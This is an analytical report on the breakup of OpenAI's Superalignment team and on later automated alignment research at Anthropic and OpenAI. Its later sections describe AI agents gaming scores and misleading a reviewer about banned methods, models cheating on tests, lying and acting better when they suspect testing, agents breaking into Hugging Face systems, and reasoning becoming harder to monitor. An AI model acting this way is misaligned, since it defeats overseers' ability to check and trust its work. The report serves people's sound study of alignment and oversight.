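OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, just over ten months after announcing it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week. According to people familiar with the team's work, Sutskever had stopped leading it in November 2023.

### Sutskever and the attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Kahn recounts that the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" taking part, and OpenAI rehired Altman. Sutskever then left the board.

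Sutskever testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He was already thinking about removing Altman by November 2022, a year before the vote and eight months before OpenAI announced the team, so a shortage of compute for the team can't have started the quarrel.

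The phrase about lying comes from a memo Sutskever wrote to the board in 2023, in which he also accused Altman of setting executives against one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, another director at the time, testified about Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever said he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he didn't want the company destroyed.

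None of these reasons is about alignment research, but they are relevant to it. The nonprofit board had the power to refuse to deploy a model, and a board can't use that power well if the chief executive misleads it. The board also changed after the vote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the board had lost three members focused on AGI safety and that there was "no turning back after that".

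According to some reports, Sutskever then co-led the team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this and said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. If they are right, Leike led the team alone for more than half of its existence.

### Dismissals and resignations in early 2024

Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024, after a board-led investigation cleared him over the events that led to his dismissal. Soon afterwards, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

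Only Aschenbrenner clearly belonged to the safety team at the time. Izmailov was a lead researcher on the weak-to-strong paper, but The Information reported that he worked on reasoning and had "also spent time on the safety team". Izmailov's dismissal is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was acting against the team.

Aschenbrenner gave his own version in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer summarized in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or algorithmic secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members and received a formal warning from human resources.

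He said the direct cause of his dismissal was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI told him that a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 was sensitive. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that the timeline was already public, because OpenAI had said it wanted to solve alignment in four years. The two aren't quite the same, since a deadline for solving alignment doesn't reveal when a company expects to build AGI. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

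Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. He was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If his account is accurate, some people at OpenAI regarded the team as a possible source of opposition. But he was defending himself, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

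Kokotajlo resigned in April, saying he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. By Kahn's count, at least six safety researchers from various teams left OpenAI in the months around the resignations of Superalignment's leaders, not including the leaders themselves.

Departing employees had a financial reason to keep quiet, so a polite farewell from this period is poor evidence that someone left satisfied. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about the equity provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting its exit paperwork.

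### Leike's reasons for resigning

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Leike wrote "I resigned" the same day, according to Fortune (2024), and gave his reasons on Friday. (Kahn dates the resignation itself to the Friday.)

Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) contrast this with Leike's much less friendly statement. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time" and that they had finally reached a breaking point.

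He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes the areas he named:

- security
- monitoring
- preparedness
- safety
- adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to trick into misbehaving
- "(super)alignment"
- confidentiality
- societal impact

Superalignment is one of eight problems Leike listed, and he wrote it as "(super)alignment", which also covers the alignment of ordinary models. He said these problems were hard and that he was concerned OpenAI wasn't "on a trajectory" to solve them. He complained that the company was unprepared for the systems it was about to build. OpenAI could have addressed much of that complaint by improving its security and its monitoring of models, without more research on superintelligence.

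He separately complained that his own team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, a period that probably began before the team existed, so he seems to have seen the shortage of compute as a recent symptom of an older problem. He did not mention the 20 per cent pledge.

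Leike ended by urging OpenAI's employees to act with the seriousness their work deserved, and said he believed they could change the company's culture.

### OpenAI's account of the reorganization

OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI started to break up the team before its leaders resigned, and their resignations can't have been the original reason for the breakup. The reorganization might have contributed to the resignations, although Leike didn't mention it among his reasons.

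Kahn describes the events in a different order. In his account, Leike resigned first, and OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company may have been carrying out a plan it had not yet explained to the whole team, or it may have called a sudden decision gradual because that sounded better. Neither report cites a document that would settle the question.

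Google and Meta had also dispersed safety or responsibility teams, and all these companies argued that such work should happen throughout the organization. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better at getting resources and a say in decisions. Which side is right may depend on the kind of work. A researcher building an assistant that finds bugs in code benefits from sitting near the people who train the latest models. Research that will matter only for superintelligence doesn't support a product, so a manager with a release date has little reason to protect it. OpenAI seemed to recognize this in 2023, when it gave the problem its own team.

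Altman first replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. On 18 May, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply signed by himself and Altman (reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*). They thanked Leike and defended the company's record, saying that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular and had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely.

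They expected future systems to combine several models with tools and to take actions for users. Delivering such systems safely would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to "hard problems such as scalable oversight". They were not sure when OpenAI would meet its safety standard for releases, and were willing to accept delays. They thought there was no proven method for reaching AGI, so OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", careful thought at every step, strong security, and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

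Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. Kahn seems right about the emphasis, but Altman and Brockman also promised safety research "targeting different timescales". The Superalignment team hadn't been a group of theorists either, since its main published result was a set of experiments.

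A feedback loop works only if people can tell when a system has gone wrong, and OpenAI had formed the Superalignment team because it expected people to lose that ability. Altman and Brockman partly acknowledged this problem by mentioning scalable oversight, but they didn't say who would work on it or with what resources. In their reply to Leike, who had accused them of having the wrong priorities, they agreed that the problems were hard but didn't mention the team, its compute or its deadline.

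### The new committee and the next departures

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, which cited WIRED. Schulman had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan with Leike and Jeffrey Wu. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, according to a LessWrong post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

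In late May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety and security decisions for all its projects. Altman initially sat on it with three other directors: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor. The committee had 90 days to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safeguards. It would then report to the full board, and OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. The announcement also said that OpenAI had begun training its next frontier model.

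The Superalignment team was supposed to discover how to control systems that nobody yet knew how to control. The committee would review how OpenAI made decisions and protected its existing work, so even an excellent committee would not have replaced the research. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, nevertheless described the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one.

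By 26 August 2024 Schulman had left too. Goldman's article of that date also lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov among the departures. Kokotajlo estimated in the article that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained.

This was Kokotajlo's count, and he had left the company four months earlier. It covered a broader group than the Superalignment team, so it doesn't show how many of the 25 reassigned people had left OpenAI. Kokotajlo didn't think the departures were coordinated and suspected that people were "individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for all of them. He described a chilling effect on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI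 answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI later disbanded two other teams whose names suggest similar work. The AGI Readiness team, which ended in late 2024, considered the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly concerned that a few companies might control most of the world's AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in 2026 that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. About half of her team left OpenAI, according to an account of her testimony on the website Sarkari Forms.

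Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and "alignment" in its name refers to that mission rather than to aligning AI models. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

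Neither team took over Superalignment's research, but OpenAI handled all three in much the same way, closing a small group with a long-term purpose and offering its members work elsewhere in the company. About half of Campbell's team left OpenAI, while all seven employees on Achiam's team transferred.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The trial was poorly suited to examining the end of the Superalignment team, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported. Some of the testimony still touched on the team.

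Sutskever told the court that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This is direct evidence of what one of the team's leaders thought, though he was speaking of his own team. His remaining share of OpenAI, worth about $7 billion, would if anything have encouraged him to protect the company. He also supported part of its defence, testifying that becoming a for-profit had been the consensus way to pay for enough computing power.

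Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards commercial products while she worked there. She doubted that it could achieve its mission without the kind of work her team did, and said that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed large amounts of compute, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

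According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team as well as her own. That date is almost certainly wrong for the Superalignment team, because news reports and OpenAI's own statements from May 2024 show that it had already ended by then. Either Campbell or the reporter may have conflated the two events.

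Other witnesses, including OpenAI's chief futurist, disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. According to MLex, the futurist testified that Musk had once called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

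### How much of the work stopped

Twelve researchers wrote the weak-to-strong paper of December 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong post counted four who had left OpenAI by May 2024: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever. Goldman's list from August adds Burns, Kirchner and Wu, so seven of the twelve had left in a little over eight months. OpenAI had also lost the man it had chosen to take over the research.

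There is much less evidence about the work. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff instead of dismissing them, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that some had joined teams where they could work on similar projects. As a severe critic of the company, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. The team's papers on CriticGPT and checkable solutions appeared after it disbanded, but most of that research must have been done earlier, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI started afterwards.

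Counting people can also overstate OpenAI's effort. If all 25 reassigned researchers had stayed but spent only one day a week on superalignment, their work would have equalled that of five full-time researchers. OpenAI did not publish how the 25 divided their time.

Leike said in 2023 that if the team missed its 2027 deadline, it would have to tell the public. In May 2024 OpenAI reassigned the researchers and their projects, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would now have to meet the deadline or tell the public if it was missed.

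## The automated alignment researcher after May 2024

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an AI system that would do alignment research and help align its successors. Work on this plan continued after the Superalignment team ended. Leike took the plan to Anthropic, where AI agents now run alignment experiments by themselves. OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but broadened its purpose beyond alignment. Sutskever started a company that has said very little publicly.

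### What Sutskever and Leike did next

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence. Two years later the company was worth about $32 billion and had shown the public no product or demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia had just agreed to invest and to supply chips that should increase the company's computing capacity tenfold. Sutskever said he had research worth scaling up, and he has argued that progress in AI now depends more on new ideas than on extra data and chips. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him as saying that the lab works on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

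These remarks are about how to build more capable AI and don't address how people would supervise it. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) speculated that SSI's first model might be close. Until the company publishes something, outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever still believes in the plan he announced with Leike.

Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic (Transformer, *No, alignment isn't solved*), has been much more open. He set out his position in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Early in 2025, he was nervous enough to write an internal memo because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. By the end of that year, he thought simple fixes worked surprisingly well.

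Leike's main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges the model's behavior. Anthropic's scores improved a lot between May and November 2025. Leike called the measure very imperfect, partly because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Anthropic's researchers found and removed a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested. The model then suspected tests less often and behaved better, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

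But Leike said this was alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it was still unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, which he calls fuzzy tasks, but had made little progress and didn't really know why.

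He nevertheless thought the automated researcher was "in sight". People could follow the work of a human-level system in their own field, and progress on many alignment problems could already be scored. For the other problems, agents could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones. Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code, and decisions that needed research taste took up a very small fraction of the team's time. But if those decisions take 2 per cent of the time, automating everything else multiplies output by at most 50, and a bad decision about what to study can waste all the work that follows from it.

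Jacob Pfau, a co-author of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, objected to the reliance on copies of one model in a reply to Leike, which he reposted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If a researcher misjudges a certain kind of result one time in ten, three independent researchers would all misjudge it only one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same model might all misjudge it nearly every time, so replication would increase confidence in the result without providing more evidence for it.

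Pfau also doubted that anyone could isolate the fuzzy parts of research and check them separately. An agent that writes an experiment's code decides along the way what to plot and which patterns to mention. He and his co-authors have warned that even correct results can lead to an overconfident conclusion if someone combines them badly.

### Rewards that a program can check

Giving alignment research a score follows a wider change in how developers train models. In 2023 the most important reward came from human raters. Since then, models have learned much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used version in which the model answers the same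 problem several times and the training algorithm compares the results:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets two answers right, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

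Nobody has to rate these answers, so a model can learn to solve problems that no rater could judge, provided a program can check the result. OpenAI's original argument was about methods that rely on human supervision. Training for ability now relies on it much less, so a model can become more capable than its raters without their help. This doesn't solve the superalignment problem and could make it arrive sooner.

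In the payments example, tests could confirm that money arrives and totals add up without anyone reading a million lines of code. But people write tests only for faults they anticipate, and a program that hides its errors might pass more tests than one that reports them. Models also learn to cheat on tests, as Leike said Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to do. Testing still relies on people to judge what to test, and they can be wrong.

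Yang and colleagues arrange training methods in levels from L0, where people judge every answer, to L4, an idealized loop in which the model, its rewards and its practice tasks all develop together. They warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. At L4, a model and its evaluator could adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard got worse. Many tasks also can't be checked mechanically. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing, and judging whether a safety argument is sound is presumably another example.

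### Agents that work on weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training is an alignment problem that researchers can score, using the performance gap recovered (PGR). In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had told nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR. Leike (2026), who worked on the study, explained the choice of problem in a post on X. He wrote that most alignment research takes taste to evaluate, so people can supervise it only weakly, and that better weak-to-strong methods would let agents work on these fuzzier problems too.

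The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward-modelling task on which OpenAI's students had usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent. The agents, each working in its own sandbox and sharing findings on a forum, recovered 97 per cent within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

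The contest was not very even, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR each time, so they chose their methods partly by their scores on the test itself. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes 0.97 an optimistic figure.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent found the answer to a yes-or-no question by changing only that prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, ignoring both the weak supervisor and the strong student. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new loopholes. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

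A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks. The researchers tried two of them on maths and coding problems, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, estimates how reliable each weak label is, and combines the two:

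combined odds = odds from the strong model × odds from the weak label

In an invented example, the strong model favours reply B by 4 to 1. The weak label favours A, and such labels are right 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of B, so the student trains towards B despite the weak label. If such labels were right 90 per cent of the time, the combined odds would favour A by 2.25 to 1. If the strong model favoured neither reply, the combined odds would equal the label's odds.

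The last case is close to what happened in production. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the half-point gain could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model in the wrong way, since they let it answer only A or B. They may be right, but for now the study's most impressive number comes from small models and one kind of data.

Even if the agents' methods transferred well, the plan would still have a gap. The agents found those methods by checking them against known answers, which nobody has for the fuzzy problems Leike has in mind.

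### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. (Kirchner had worked on checkable solutions at OpenAI.) The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and they had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score their best method closed.

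| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its output | 60 |
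| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26 |

For each failure, the work went as follows:

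1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each chose a method and described it in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. Two AI monitors checked the code. One looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model, and the other for differences between the code and the paper.
4. The agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
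5. The agents shared their scores and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score well. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 30 per cent on all three would score 30. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

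Because of the cheating in April, the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models nearly always behaved better in open-ended audits.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and all had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, it closed 67 per cent of the gap, compared with 10 per cent for the best human idea. On three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

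Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. People submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while five agents training for half an hour at a time could test up to about 60 methods in 6.4 hours and learn from each. The scoring also penalizes a single weak spot, which one more attempt might have fixed.

The researchers' other reason is that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size might matter for sycophancy, where the agents led by 26 per cent to 12, but it can't explain their lead on jailbreaks.

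The comparison does show how cheap it has become to try ideas. At $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost about $960 for a 48-hour run, not counting the chips. One person working eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But in April, agents had done much better when each was given a different broad direction, because otherwise they all drifted towards the same few approaches. Both results make sense if agents benefit from being given different directions but not from being told exactly what to try. Even in August they stayed close to the literature, and on sycophancy 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one published technique. All the runs drew on a survey of human research,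 so the experiment doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas.

A small trial at the end comes closest to Leike's original plan. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself, against an audit covering all ten failures. In 60 hours it tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

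This is one link of Leike's chain, but an easy one, because the two models were almost equally capable and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for results on the same kind of audit that measured its success, and people had decided what counted as a failure.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned method. The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8, which confirmed the suspected cases, was judging copies of itself. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. OpenAI's plan had called for testing such checks on models trained to deceive, which this experiment did not do.

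The researchers also acknowledge that agents can't improve a score for a failure nobody has measured, and that the most dangerous failures may be new ones. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which is too slow for hundreds of trials. They chose tasks with public benchmarks to keep flawed human judges from deciding the outcome, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work for research that only a human can judge.

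### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

In a livestream in autumn 2025, Pachocki set two dates for OpenAI. The Information reported that he expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, and that it was making strong progress towards the second. Fortune (2026) reported that the system planned for 2028 would set its own research questions.

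OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. An intern by this definition is useful but needs direction from someone who understands the work.

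OpenAI's goal has also changed, from an automated alignment researcher in 2023 to an automated AI researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment. The figures it published don't separate the two kinds of research, so they can't show whether automation is helping capabilities research more than alignment.

OpenAI said it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and could not assume that alignment would keep pace. It promised to slow or stop if it could not make a system safe enough. In July, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

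OpenAI's own figures show that such a restriction can have a limited effect. In the week after the company tightened security around its new model, Astra, on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

OpenAI has supervised these systems partly by reading their written reasoning. According to a second-hand summary on the website Frontier Voices, Pachocki explained in October 2025 that if training never rewards or punishes part of a model's reasoning, the model is less likely to learn to disguise its thinking there. Leike had argued for keeping checks out of training for the same reason. Pachocki reportedly called OpenAI's approach fragile.

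Leike's case for the automated alignment researcher assumes that people can read and understand its work. That assumption may already be failing. In September 2026, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming, and OpenAI itself said that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. People could still check the automated researcher's code and results without its reasoning, but they would find it harder to tell an honest mistake from sabotage.

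### Nine months before the deadline

The automated researcher should have been mostly finished by July 2026, according to the timetable Leike gave on Filan's podcast, AXRP. The abilities have arrived only a little late, since OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's agents can both do the small, well-defined tasks he had in mind.

However, OpenAI doesn't expect its full researcher until March 2028. That is 20 months after Leike's date for a mostly finished system and eight months after the deadline for solving the whole problem.

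There is less progress to report on trust. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. Pachocki said in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes him and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reported that Altman told Fortune, speaking of the industry, "We have not solved alignment."

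OpenAI had said that success would include convincing other researchers that it had solved the problem, and in October 2026 its own chief executive wasn't claiming that OpenAI had solved it. A good enough automated researcher might still work very fast, as Leike hoped, but on OpenAI's schedule it would start after the deadline.

Traders on a play-money prediction market in 2023 gave the project a 15 per cent chance of success, which now looks too high. In January 2026 Leike wrote that he had never been more optimistic about alignment, and that there might not be much time left to work out how to align a superintelligence.

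## What the episode shows about OpenAI's belief in the problem

The claim that OpenAI believed its own account of superalignment could mean that its researchers believed it, that its leaders did, or that its budget reflected it.

The researchers' belief is the easiest to establish. In July 2023 a member of the new team called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team, according to Shapira, and several members later left good jobs, Leike in open protest. The leaders' belief is harder to judge. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out because it didn't care about them, and in 2023 he signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But by 2026 he was telling the New Yorker, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." The least flattering evidence is the team's share of OpenAI's compute,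 which was reportedly 1 or 2 per cent.

In July 2023, OpenAI asserted that people would be unable to supervise much smarter systems, that this would happen soon enough to justify using a fifth of its chips on the problem then, and that a separate team building an automated alignment researcher was the right response. Someone could accept the first claim without the second, or the first two without the third. Disbanding the team is good evidence that OpenAI no longer thought the team was the right response. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI thought the problem less urgent, and very weak evidence that it thought the problem wasn't real.

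### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the record fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The framing was mainly for recruitment and reputation | A striking promise with no plan to deliver it, and no costly safety measures later | Partly. An executive reportedly called the pledge unrealistic, but OpenAI accepted real costs in 2026 |
| Researchers believed it and management did not | A shortage of compute from the start; researchers leave; managers drop the subject | Partly. Many researchers left, but some of the believers were senior managers |
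| The company believed it, but products won each marginal decision | Many small refusals and no decision to cancel; more spending once safety failures threaten the business | Mostly. It doesn't explain why an executive would call the pledge unrealistic from the outset |
| OpenAI came to prefer learning from deployed models | A change of view after July 2023; the work continues in other teams | Partly. Work continued, but OpenAI held this view before it created the team |
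| The team lost its protector in November 2023 | Enough compute before the conflict and too little afterwards | Partly. The shortage got worse, but no source says the team ever had its full share |

Several of these could be true at once, and evidence for one often supports another. Leike's complaint about "shiny products", for example, fits at least three of them.

### When the refusals began

Sutskever's absence can explain why the shortage got worse, but not why there was one. If losing him were the whole explanation, the team should have been well supplied between July and November 2023, and none of Kahn's sources reported that.

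The team lost Sutskever as its protector because of a conflict that was partly about whether OpenAI could be trusted with the problem. The New Yorker reported that he had concluded that Altman's conduct did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The loss of a protector also depends on one of the other explanations, because if a team needs one senior ally to get a budget, the company's other leaders already have different priorities.

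The explanation about marginal decisions could hold even if everyone was sincere. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, or 16 times in four years. Suppose that each time, a manager moves the superalignment team's chips to a product launch and intends to return them the next quarter. Each decision looks reasonable, because the delay takes up only a sixteenth of the schedule and the launch brings in customers now. After 16 such decisions, the four years are over and the team has received none of its chips, even though nobody voted to cancel the project.

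The team lasted for only three or four rounds, but executives also refused its requests for extra chips between rounds. The main evidence against this explanation is that Murati reportedly told Leike the commitment had never been realistic, which doesn't sound like a postponement. She might have been speaking only for herself, as the person who had to find chips for a promise Altman had wanted to make.

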